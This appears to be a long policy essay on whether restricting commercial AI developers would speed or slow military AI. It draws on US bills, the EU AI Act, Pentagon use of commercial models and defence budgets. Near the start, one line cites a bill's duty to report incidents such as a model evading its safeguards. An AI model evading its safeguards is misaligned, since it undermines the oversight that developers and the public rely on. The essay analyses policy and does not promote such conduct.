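The exceptions are fairly generous. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, remain lawful. Supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles and drones also remain lawful if they don't target people. For anything else, the Secretary may ask Congress for permission, and the department may field the weapon only if Congress passes a joint resolution naming it. The permission lapses after three years.

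The bill is aimed at the Pentagon, but it also affects companies through their contracts. A supplier of frontier models would have to report the theft of a model within 72 hours of discovering it, and certain other problems, such as a model evading its safeguards, within seven days. The bill does not limit how a company trains its models or sells them to the public, so OpenAI could continue doing both as before even if the Pentagon gave up a whole category of weapons.

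A law can therefore be written to regulate either private developers or military AI without the other, but passing such a law is harder. S. 4656 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on the day it was introduced, and congress.wiki lists no progress on Slotkin's bill after its introduction. Limits on the Pentagon usually become law, if at all, as clauses of the yearly defence authorisation act. The act for fiscal year 2025, for example, states that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of policy is much weaker than Gillibrand's ban, but Congress agreed to it without regulating any AI company.

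These bills are more closely linked in their politics than in their texts. Gizmodo describes the push to limit military AI as a Democratic one, and the most sweeping bill against the companies comes from the party's progressive wing. President Trump rejects heavy regulation of AI companies, and his administration is expanding military AI as fast as it can. If this pattern is typical, the politicians most willing to restrict companies are also the most willing to restrict military AI, and electing more of them would tend to produce more of both kinds of restriction. That would count against the claim that the decisions are unrelated, and also against Tabarrok's view, because he feared the opposite correlation.

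This reasoning applies only to the people who propose the bills, and a bill needs other people's votes to pass. The FRONTIER Act, the one bill that excludes the federal government's lawful activity, has sponsors from both parties. A law restricting companies might well need votes from members who want military AI to grow.

### Europe since the AI Act

Europe is the only place where a major law on AI companies has coincided with a large military build-up. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

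Military effort grew throughout. According to the European Defence Agency, the EU's member states spent €343 billion on defence in 2024, 19% more than the year before, and expected to spend €381 billion in 2025. Governments seldom publish the share that goes to AI, but some individual commitments are public. France set up a military AI agency in May 2024, the month EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval, with a budget of about €300 million a year. Helsing, a German company that makes military AI software and drones, raised €600 million from investors in June 2025. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement for access to models from Mistral, a French developer that also sells to civilian customers and must comply with the Act.

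The Mistral agreement resembles the hypothetical case of the company that sells to both banks and an army. It shows that regulating a general-purpose developer needn't stop its own government from buying its models for military use. The French government evidently saw no contradiction in supporting the Act and building up its military AI in the same month.

Because of the war in Ukraine, it is not possible to conclude either that the Act pushed money into exempt military work or that it had no effect on military AI. European governments were already raising their defence budgets when the Act entered into force, two and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The war also showed them how useful drones and software could be on a battlefield. In June 2025, NATO's members set a target of spending 5% of economic output on defence and related security by 2035, partly because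 they doubted that the United States would go on protecting them. All of this would have raised military AI spending in Europe even without the Act.

In the formula, the war raised g while the Act was changing r. Even if Europe's military AI doubled, that wouldn't show whether the Act had increased or reduced the growth. Military AI might have grown even faster if European developers had faced fewer rules.

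Britain is a rough comparison, because it responded to the same war without passing its own AI Act. In its 2025 defence review, the government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons. So European governments were putting large sums into military AI whether or not they had regulated the companies, which is consistent with the war driving the spending. But Britain differs from the EU in many other ways, and a single announcement can't replace a comparison of spending over time.

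Europe would be an imperfect test even without the war, because the Act was not meant to halt training, so governments have little lost commercial progress to replace. They could respond very differently to a pause like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

The differences between EU members are somewhat more informative. The same Act applies in Poland, which spends more than 4% of its economic output on defence, and in Ireland, which spends well under 1%. Poland borders Ukraine and Russia's Kaliningrad region, while Ireland is neutral and far from Russia. The two governments have made very different military choices under the same rules for AI companies, apparently because of geography and history. That supports Mathers's claim that other things mostly determine how much a state militarises. But the comparison can't show whether either country would have spent slightly more or less on military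 AI without the Act, because the Act applies to both.

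## The view that restriction favours military AI

Tabarrok expects a legislature to restrict AI companies but not armies, even if it is free to restrict both, because of its members' incentives. He regards a government as thousands of people who each look after their own interests. Officials gain little by preventing a global catastrophe, because most of the victims would live in other countries and the worst might come after the next election. He compares AI to public debt and climate change, where governments leave large burdens to foreigners and people not yet born. A military advantage over rivals, however, brings officials rewards at home and in the near term.

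He thinks these incentives will lead to rules that protect well-organised groups, such as copyright holders and drivers' unions, from AI. As evidence he cites a 2023 Senate hearing at which one senator asked about royalties for local news and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. He expects governments to go on using AI for weapons, predictive policing and propaganda, so the law would restrict many fairly harmless uses and leave the most dangerous ones alone.

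People who campaign for AI safety hope to change these incentives. Tabarrok warns them with the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. He admits that the environmental laws of the 1970s went against what the government wanted and bound it more strictly than anyone else. But he says oil and gas projects now have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack. The example only partly supports him, because campaigners did win a law that bound the state, which is hard to explain if officials only follow the incentives he describes. Still, a pause that began with no military exemption could acquire one within a few years.

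Mathers thought this too pessimistic. As evidence that governments don't reliably neglect safety, he noted that a member of President Biden's cabinet had wanted Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, in a top job at the government's new AI safety body. That body's later history supports Tabarrok's view. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the body gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

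Tabarrok's argument may also apply to companies, which would weaken it. A government that cares mainly about beating its rivals, and buys its best AI from companies, has a military reason to leave the companies alone too. Abiri, who has a similar view of governments' motives, describes countries dropping safeguards that might slow their own developers because they fear losing to China or the United States. If Abiri is right, countries whose armies depend heavily on companies should rarely combine strict rules for companies with none for the army.

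### Slower overall, but more military

Tabarrok claims only that the worst uses will speed up relative to the rest. The supply argument's formula can test this using the ratio of military progress to commercial progress, with commercial progress standing in for civilian AI. Both equal 1 before the law, so the ratio starts at 1. Under the same assumptions as before, the law cuts commercial progress by 40%, to 0.6, while the state's own effort stays the same. If the army gets 30% of its progress from companies, military progress falls to 0.88 and the ratio rises about 47%, to 0.88/0.6, or 1.47. If the army gets 90% from companies, its progress falls to 0.64 and the ratio rises about 7%.

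With d for the dependence share and r for the cut in commercial progress, the ratio rises by

(1 − d)r/(1 − r)

This is above zero whenever the law slows companies at all and the army gets less than 100% of its progress from them.

| Share of military progress from companies | Cut in commercial progress | Military progress after the law | Rise in the military-to-civilian ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
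| 30% | 40% | 0.88 | 47% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.64 | 7% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.19 | 90% |
| 100% | 40% | 0.60 | none |

Multiplying the two sources of progress, rather than adding them, changes the result only slightly and gives rises of 43% and 5% instead of 47% and 7%. If the army has a backlog of models it hasn't yet absorbed, it may keep its old pace for some years, and the ratio would be up 67% in the meantime.

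If an army depends partly on commercial AI, the ratio stays at 1 only if the state cuts its own effort as sharply as the law cuts commercial progress. A pause that also bound military laboratories might do that. Tabarrok's argument therefore requires governments to exempt their own military AI work from the restrictions, but not to expand it in response.

Tabarrok's relative claim therefore holds under weak assumptions, even though military progress falls in every row of the table, as Mathers would expect. They can still disagree about whether the ratio matters. Someone who fears military AI should prefer 36% less military progress even if the ratio rises by 7%. A higher ratio need not mean that the military has benefited. If a law cut commercial progress by 90%, the ratio would nearly double for the heavily dependent army, but that army's progress would fall by 81%.

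The ratio does matter where civilians have to defend themselves against states. If a hospital's security software falls further behind a foreign intelligence agency's hacking tools, the hospital may be worse off even though both have less capable AI than they otherwise would.

The calculation also wrongly equates military AI with Tabarrok's "dystopian uses". The Pentagon's use of chatbots for paperwork is military but not dystopian. Crime prediction by police is a dystopian use outside the military, and a police force that buys the software from a company could lose it under a strict law.

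### Cheaper researchers and chips

An absolute increase in military AI activity is harder to achieve, because the state's own effort would have to grow by more than 17% in the low-dependence case and more than 360% in the high-dependence case. Anyone who predicts such an increase needs to explain where the extra effort would come from.

Part of any increase in military AI activity could come from people and machines that companies no longer use. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American survey data on pay to study the effect of increased government research spending. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists hardly changes when pay rises, so much of the extra money raises the pay of the same people. The effect was largest in defence-related fields, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Companies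 then have to pay more too. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article on the research, quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers that get no federal money but must match the higher pay of electrical engineers.

Goolsbee studied increases in government hiring, not decreases in company hiring. But if the number of researchers is nearly fixed, a law that cuts companies' demand for them should also make them cheaper for the state. Suppose pay falls by 20%, and salaries make up 60% of a defence laboratory's costs. The same budget then buys about 14% more research. If chips and everything else also become 20% cheaper, it buys 25% more. That would be enough for an absolute increase in the case of the army that gets 30% of its progress from companies, but far too little for the one that gets 90%.

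Later work suggests that the effect may be smaller, or may not last. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found that when governments in rich countries paid for more research, much of it for defence, companies also raised their own research spending. The increase reflected more researchers, not just higher pay. If the supply of researchers is that flexible, pay would fall less when companies cut back. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, argued that subsidising companies' demand for scientists achieves little unless universities train more of them. A long pause could reduce the number trained by putting students off the field, and the state would then lose its supply of cheap researchers.

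The researchers also have to want to work for the government. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a protest against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Many people who train frontier models are not American citizens and could not easily get a US security clearance. But some researchers would still go, especially if they had lost their jobs. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* cites a Financial Times report that half a dozen engineers from Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon's terms, were working inside the National Security Agency (NSA).

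The state might get chips more easily, at least at first. If a cap on training left companies with chips they couldn't use, the state could buy or rent them cheaply. However, the companies could still run finished models for customers under such a cap, and they would probably move many of the chips to that work. A stricter law that also reduced sales would free more chips, but it would remove the revenue that pays for new ones. Chip designers can afford to develop a new generation every year or two because AI companies buy so many chips. A defence ministry might therefore get cheap chips for a few years but then have to wait longer for better ones.

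### When only the companies stop

One fear raised in the comments on Tabarrok's essay is a "selective pause", in which companies must stop training models but the state need not. Defence laboratories would then have the most capable models. Tabarrok adds that governments may be less interested in safety techniques than companies, or less skilled at them. If so, those models would be held by organisations less able than companies to control them.

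Defence laboratories could take the lead almost at once, because the army could keep using the last model that companies finished before the pause, and any improvement on it would be the best AI in the country. But the lead might be very small. If commercial progress stops completely, the formula puts military progress at 1 − d of its previous rate. During a two-year pause, an army that had relied on companies for 90% of its progress would make only about ten weeks' worth of progress at its old rate. An army that had relied on them for 30% would make about 17 months' worth. Both armies would be ahead of the companies but would have made less progress than they would have without the pause.

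The American military doesn't seem close to running its own frontier laboratory. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told national security agencies to maintain "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". Small Wars Journal (2026) calls this a "tacit admission" that secrecy rules and slow purchasing have left the armed forces behind the commercial market. For now, the plan is mostly to get other people's models faster, though the memorandum also calls for an advanced computing roadmap, which might one day help the government train large models itself.

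The prediction is more plausible if a military exemption also covers private companies. A law might stop OpenAI from training models for the public but let it train one under contract for the Pentagon, much as the EU's AI Act exempts systems made exclusively for military use. The researchers and chips could then stay where they are, though somebody would have to pay for them.

The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each of the Pentagon's $200 million contracts is at most 2% of that. The Pentagon could find $10 billion over three years, since this would take only about a third of one percent of its $1 trillion budget each year. But the leading developers spend much more than the bill's minimum, and they raise a lot of it from investors who expect ordinary customers to pay it back. Without those customers,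 Congress would have to provide the money.

### Taking over the companies

A government could also take over development entirely. Officials frightened enough to stop companies from training larger models might not trust them to resume later, and might not trust rival states to stop. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build human-level AI. He compared it to the Manhattan Project. In July 2024 Tabarrok published a post titled *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*.

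A takeover could raise military AI much more than cheap researchers could, because it would change the dependence share. Once the state owned the laboratories, their research would no longer be commercial, so an army that had relied on companies for 90% of its progress would rely mostly on its own government. The other obstacles would remain. Staff could resign, and a nationalised OpenAI that stopped selling ChatGPT would need taxpayers to replace the subscription revenue.

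It is less clear that regulation would cause a takeover. Alarm about AI might cause both regulation and a takeover. In that case, rejecting a bill to regulate companies would leave the alarm in place and remove one of the milder responses to it. Regulation might even make a takeover less likely, since officials who can inspect a laboratory have less need to own it.

But a modest scheme could also grow. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this argument about the executive order on testing that Trump signed in June 2026. He warned that such open-ended orders can give officials more ways to control how companies develop and use AI (quoted in Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

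American officials were alarmed by AI models in 2026 but still left them with the companies. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Emil Michael put models such as Anthropic's Mythos in a category of "cyber weapons", but concluded that the companies had a responsibility to be careful with them. In September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Each also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January 2027. This is decent evidence that alarm doesn't automatically lead to a government takeover. But the Trump administration dislikes regulating AI companies, and a government willing to impose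 a pause might behave differently.

### Early access for the security agencies

Oversight of companies can also benefit the military directly by letting security agencies see new models first. The 90-day review that President Trump dropped in May 2026 would have had the NSA run classified evaluations of new models before their public release, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. A former federal official who had seen the draft order told CyberScoop that agencies used to need "a lot of hand holding" from the companies but now felt ready for them to "just give us your tool".

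Trump postponed the signing on 21 May, a few hours before it was due. Lennett reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks had campaigned against the draft overnight. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026).

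He signed a new version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It lets companies choose whether to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models fall into this category, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order also states that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing. *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could run the government's review alongside their other preparations and release models on time.

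The change from 90 days to 30 is an example of the behaviour Abiri describes, because fear of China led the government to weaken its own scheme for companies. But the weakened scheme is also the most plausible case of oversight that increases military AI in absolute terms. If Sacks is right that the review doesn't delay anything, the military loses nothing from slower commercial progress, so even a small benefit is a net gain. Lennett reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Thierer called it a "significant win for the military-industrial complex", and both could be right.

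The benefit is probably small. A 30-day preview would put the NSA about two months ahead of the Pentagon's target for installing new models, or somewhat more if trusted partners get the model before the public does.

Testing a model also differs from using it in operations, which Trump addressed in a separate document, NSPM-11, three days after he signed the order. The order makes the government's access subject to requirements on "use" as well as confidentiality, which could mean that testers may not use a model in operations. Outsiders can't check this, because the administration finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the things outsiders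 did not know.

Testing a model's hacking ability is hard to separate from using it, because a test of whether the model can find unknown flaws in real software may produce a list of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review as giving agencies time to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses. Britain's intelligence services got access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, according to an Axios report relayed in The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. In August 2026, a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

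The Decoder reports that the NSA was already using Mythos in April, when Anthropic had limited access to about 40 organisations. The agency therefore did not need the June order to get the model. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* describes the use as offensive, although TechSpot notes that it is unclear whether the agency has used the model in active campaigns.

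Government limits on a model can also reduce the agency's access. According to DiMolfetta (2026), White House limits cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, a later version, three weeks after Trump signed the order (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

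## How far armed forces depend on commercial models

The 30% and 90% dependence shares in the calculations above could both be realistic for the same army, because its chatbots and drones come from very different sources.

Any overall estimate of how far the armed forces depend on commercial models would depend mostly on what is counted. American military AI is mostly commercial when measured by users, because the 2 million or so people who use GenAI.mil each week rely on companies' models. Commercial models probably account for a much smaller share of spending. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics (supplying troops under attack). Most of that would presumably buy hardware with no frontier model in it.

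The effect of a cap on frontier training also depends on which commercial research an army uses, because the cap would not restrict other commercial AI research. Suppose an army gets half of its progress in recognising tanks in photographs from companies, and a tenth of that half from frontier models. A complete halt to frontier training would then reduce its progress by 5%. If it got 70% of its progress in hacking from companies, and nine-tenths of that from frontier models, the same halt would reduce that progress by 63%. These numbers are invented, but a halt probably would slow hacking much more than tank recognition.

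### Chatbots, planning and intelligence

GenAI.mil, the US Department of Defense's AI portal, opened in December 2025 and had a million users within two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. Cameron Stanley's figures for AI use before and after the launch imply a 25-fold increase in nine months. Companies built all the portal's main models (Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok), and the department supplies the secure network, the documents and the users.

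BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some staff doubted whether GenAI.mil improved on older military chatbots such as the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT. Those two seem to have run on models that companies had already released, rather than on a military-built alternative to Gemini.

The dependence share for office work is close to 100%. But a halt at the frontier would do little harm, because staff could keep using existing models, which can already do most of what people ask of them. A person familiar with uses at OpenAI told Fortune that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and consists of routine documents in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). BGR's users praised the portal for writing memos, slides and award packages,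 though some questioned whether it could do much more.

Planning and intelligence analysis are harder. Analysts want a model to read thousands of reports and find any that conflict, and a mistake there does more harm than a badly written memo. Palantir's Maven software includes language models for this kind of work. Maven uses Anthropic's Claude, according to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). In wargaming, models can reduce the number of analysts needed to write scenarios, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*.

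The military contributes more to AI for intelligence analysis than to AI for office work, because it has intelligence that no company has seen. But it still relies on a commercial model to read that intelligence, and a more reliable model would help a lot. A halt to commercial model development would probably slow progress in intelligence analysis noticeably after a few years, once analysts had learned to get the most out of the models they had.

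### Hacking and defending networks

As the NSA's reliance on Mythos suggested, a halt would probably matter soonest in cyber operations. A contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gives some idea of how much language models contribute there. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave the teams access to their models, and the teams combined these with older techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program odd inputs until it crashes. The systems found 37% of the flaws planted by the organisers at the semifinal in August 2024, and 86% at the final a year later. Better models were probably one reason for the improvement, though the teams also had another year to improve the rest of their systems.

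The Pentagon funded the contest, outside teams built the systems, and companies supplied the language models. The NSA has assets that no commercial laboratory has, such as access to foreign networks and decades of experience breaking into them. It must therefore depend on companies for well under 100% of its hacking capability, but what it does get from them comes almost entirely from frontier models.

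Budgets don't help estimate the share. MeriTalk reports that the 2027 request includes $20.5 billion for cyber capabilities, but that covers network security in general, including a redesign that requires users to be verified even when they are already inside the network.

### Finding targets

Maven is also the main American system for finding targets, a function that predates the chatbots. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, with Google as its partner, to pick out objects in drone footage. The Belfer Center reports that the project used convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to recognise shapes from labelled pictures. Researchers developed the basic design in the 1980s, and it became the standard method after 2012.

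Palantir has since built a much larger platform around the image recognition. Algorithms trained on millions of labelled images mark possible targets, and another component proposes a weapon for each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. About 20 people in an Army corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. Stanley said Maven helped the United States strike 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day, in the first 38 days of its 2026 war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These claims come from officials and people close to the programme, and a count of targets doesn't show how many were correctly chosen.

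Use of Maven is also growing quickly. Harper quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, as saying that it went from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 in September. The Marine Corps then expanded its licences from 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). The counts are uncertain, since Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 active users in March.

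A halt to frontier AI development would hardly affect Maven's image recognition. To improve it, the military needs more labelled pictures, better sensors and secure computers. Mazol said that the department can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and he called computing power one of its biggest challenges. A shortage of its own secure computers probably limits the department's image-recognition models more than any decision by OpenAI.

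The share of military AI that depends on commercial models is still well above zero. Universities and companies did much of the research behind modern image recognition, and Google helped build the first version of Maven. But most of that research is now public. If Maven's version of Claude were no longer updated, Maven would still find vehicles in photographs, and only its ability to answer questions about them would stop improving.

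### Drones and other autonomous weapons

Evidence from Ukraine suggests that battlefield autonomy relies on small models, many of them old by the standards of the field. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025) describes developers who retrain publicly available models on battlefield footage and run them on cheap chips aboard the drone. Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

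A frontier model would be the wrong choice for the drone because it needs a data centre, which the drone can't reach when Russian jamming cuts its radio link. That jamming is the main reason for putting software on board.

YOLO ("you only look once") is a well-known family of programs for spotting objects in video. Joseph Redmon, then a student at the University of Washington, and his co-authors published the first version in 2015. In 2020 Redmon announced that he had stopped computer vision research because of its military uses and its effect on privacy. By then the code was public, and other people kept improving it. A law on frontier developers would have even less effect than his decision to stop, because anyone can train a program of this size on a few ordinary graphics chips.

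More advanced weapons don't necessarily need frontier models either. In a 2020 DARPA contest, a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The program had learned by trial and error in a simulator, a method that Google's DeepMind and other commercial laboratories had done a lot to develop. It therefore drew partly on commercial research, but it wasn't a version of a commercial chatbot.

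The huge growth in planned American drone spending is weak evidence of how far the armed forces depend on frontier developers, because much of the money would go on building drones and keeping them working. Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* reports that the 2027 request for programmes under the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office, covers procurement, research, training and sustainment.

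Frontier models could still matter in two ways. A commander might one day use them to direct a swarm of drones in plain language, and defence engineers can already use commercial coding models to write drone software faster. A halt would leave those engineers with the coding models they already have.

The table's shares for each use are guesses based on who does which part of the work. Someone who knew the classified programmes might change them a lot.

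| Use | Example | Who built the model | Dependence share | Effect of a frontier halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | GenAI.mil | Google, OpenAI, xAI | Over 90% | Small, because current models are good enough |
| Planning and intelligence | Language model in Maven | Anthropic | 80–90% | Moderate, after a delay |
| Cyber operations | Mythos at the NSA | Anthropic | 60–80% | Large and fairly quick |
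| Targeting and image analysis | Image recognition in Maven | Google at first, then other contractors and the department | 40–60% | Small |
| Drones and autonomous weapons | Guidance on Ukrainian drones | Small developers, starting from public models | 30–50% | Very small |

Smaller countries' armed forces probably depend more on commercial models. The Belfer Center points out that many of these countries cannot build national models because of the cost of staff, computers and data, and because of export controls on advanced chips. They can license a commercial model instead. If the supplier's models stopped improving, a small army with no AI laboratory would have no AI development of its own to expand.

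### The 2026 strategy and the $200 million agreements

The Pentagon's leaders expect to keep relying on companies. In its January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) describes military AI as a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old", and he made the 30-day target a primary criterion for buying models. He also told programme managers to insist on systems whose parts other suppliers can replace without the main contractor's help.

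If the Pentagon succeeds in adopting existing commercial models, a halt to frontier AI development will affect it sooner, because it will have fewer models left to adopt.

The memo is a statement of ambition, and not all of it concerns frontier models. Hegseth listed combat data from two decades of military and intelligence operations among America's advantages, and said no other military could replicate it. One of his seven priority projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology developers to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. A halt would not affect the data, and it probably would not affect most of Swarm Forge.

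The department's four 2025 agreements, worth up to $800 million in total, are better evidence than the memo because they are commitments. Its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2025) described a "commercial-first approach" when it announced them.

The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows" for military tasks. The department was paying to apply models that investors and other customers had largely funded. We would expect this if the dependence share were high, at least for uses that involve language models.

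### $725 billion against the defence budget

The four largest spenders among technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. That is about 54 times the $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in the American defence budget for fiscal year 2026, as reported by Tom's Hardware. Of the $13.4 billion, $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft and only $1.2 billion was for supporting AI software, about one six-hundredth of the companies' planned spending.

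The gap narrows sharply in the request for 2027. Besides the $53.6 billion for autonomy and drones, MeriTalk reports $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, the systems that connect the services. If the two amounts don't overlap, they total about $112 billion, and the companies' figure is only six and a half times larger.

Congress may not provide that much. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says $46 billion of the $58.5 billion is multi-year "mandatory" investment, which would come outside the annual defence appropriations. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* puts $102.5 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy in that category. The annual spending bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous weapons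 group. Approved money can also take a long time to spend. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee complains that the department had committed only half of an earlier one-time sum almost a year after Congress passed it.

The $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" is the part of the request most likely to reduce dependence on companies. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) gives a figure of $29.5 billion for 2027, to build secure data centres and buy supercomputers and chips. Mazol described the centres as government-owned but run by contractors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, so $29.5 billion might buy about half a gigawatt. The state could use some of that computing power to train a large model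 of its own.

But owning the building would remove only part of the Pentagon's dependence on companies. It would still buy chips whose development commercial customers had paid for, and it would need researchers who know how to train a frontier model. In the supply argument's terms, the arsenal could considerably increase the state's own effort. However, the Pentagon asked for it when no law restricted companies, so the request isn't evidence that such a law would lead the government to build one.

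The comparison with the $725 billion leaves out a great deal:

- Capital spending is mostly buildings and equipment. The same data centres also run search engines, online shops and ordinary cloud services, and only some of their chips ever train a frontier model.
- The four companies' total omits researchers' salaries, and it omits what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI spend themselves.
- The defence lines include airframes, boats and communications equipment, but they miss secret programmes and AI inside other weapons. Tom's Hardware cites a count of more than 685 AI projects tied to weapons systems.
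- The companies' plans cover the calendar year 2026, while fiscal year 2027 began in October.

Differing definitions make spending even harder to compare. The Belfer Center cites an estimate that global military spending on AI was $9.2 billion in 2023 and would reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The United States alone has requested more than that for 2027 under one budget heading, largely because the heading includes data centres and command systems.

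Most commercial spending produces nothing an army wants, so neither ratio measures how much armies depend on companies. Even if companies spend 54 times as much, armies don't necessarily get 98% of their progress from them. The comparison does show that a state could not easily replace the whole commercial industry. To make up for a halt in commercial development, though, it would only have to replace the research its army uses. That would cost far less than $725 billion a year, but might still cost more than the Pentagon has ever spent on AI.

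### What the spillover studies measured

Economists have studied spillovers between military and commercial research for decades, but mostly from the military to the commercial side.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen used data on industries across the OECD countries and individual firms in France to study whether government research funding replaces private funding or attracts more of it. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to roughly 4% to 6% more privately funded research, depending on the version of the paper. Governments may fund industries that are growing anyway. To account for this, the researchers predicted each industry's defence research funding from changes in national defence research spending, which tend to follow wars and politics. An industry such as aerospace gets more when the total rises, whatever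 its own prospects.

That result concerns the effect of state research on companies, while Mathers's argument depends on an effect in the opposite direction. It is still relevant to the claim that a government could replace lost commercial research. In normal times, extra defence research seems to lead to some extra private research. Under a law that capped private training, companies might not be allowed to respond that way, and the state would get less for its money than the study suggests.

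*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to examining the right direction of influence. The US Air Force had long run competitions for small research contracts in which it specified what it wanted. From 2018 it also ran "open" competitions, in which firms proposed whatever they thought the Air Force might use. The paper compares firms that scored just high enough to win with firms that just missed, since the two groups should otherwise be very similar.

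Winning an open contract raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital by about 5 percentage points, and its chance of later getting a military contract outside the programme by about 7. Winning a conventional contract had no detectable effect on either, but it made the firm more likely to win further contracts in the same programme.

The venture capital result measures a benefit to commercial work, while the later military contracts measure a transfer from firms to the armed forces. The contracts suggest that an army's gains from commercial technology depend partly on how it buys. If so, the Pentagon's dependence share can change, and the commercial-first policy has probably raised it. But most of the firms were small, the contracts were tiny by the standards of frontier AI, and the researchers didn't estimate what fraction of the Air Force's progress came from companies.

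Spillover from commercial to military work is much less well measured than the reverse. Economists studying spillover from military to commercial work can start with the research budgets that governments publish. To measure how much commercial research contributes to military work, they would need to know what a secret military system can do and how much worse it would be without a particular piece of that research.

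### Doubts about using commercial models in war

Some researchers think armed forces should not depend on commercial models for their most dangerous work. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) criticise using these models for intelligence, surveillance and target selection. According to the AI Now Institute's summary of the paper, they argue that public debate has focused on whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while commercial models already pose underappreciated risks to civilians.

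They object partly to where the models come from. Khlaaf told Defense One that some companies were offering models to the military that had already been trained on commercial data, rather than purely on military data. A model trained on the public internet has absorbed personal information about ordinary people, which could help someone track them. An enemy can also plant misleading material online in the hope that it ends up in the training data. The three researchers conclude that military AI may need to be insulated from commercial models altogether.

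Hegseth, by contrast, tells the department in his memo to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't quite do what people intend.

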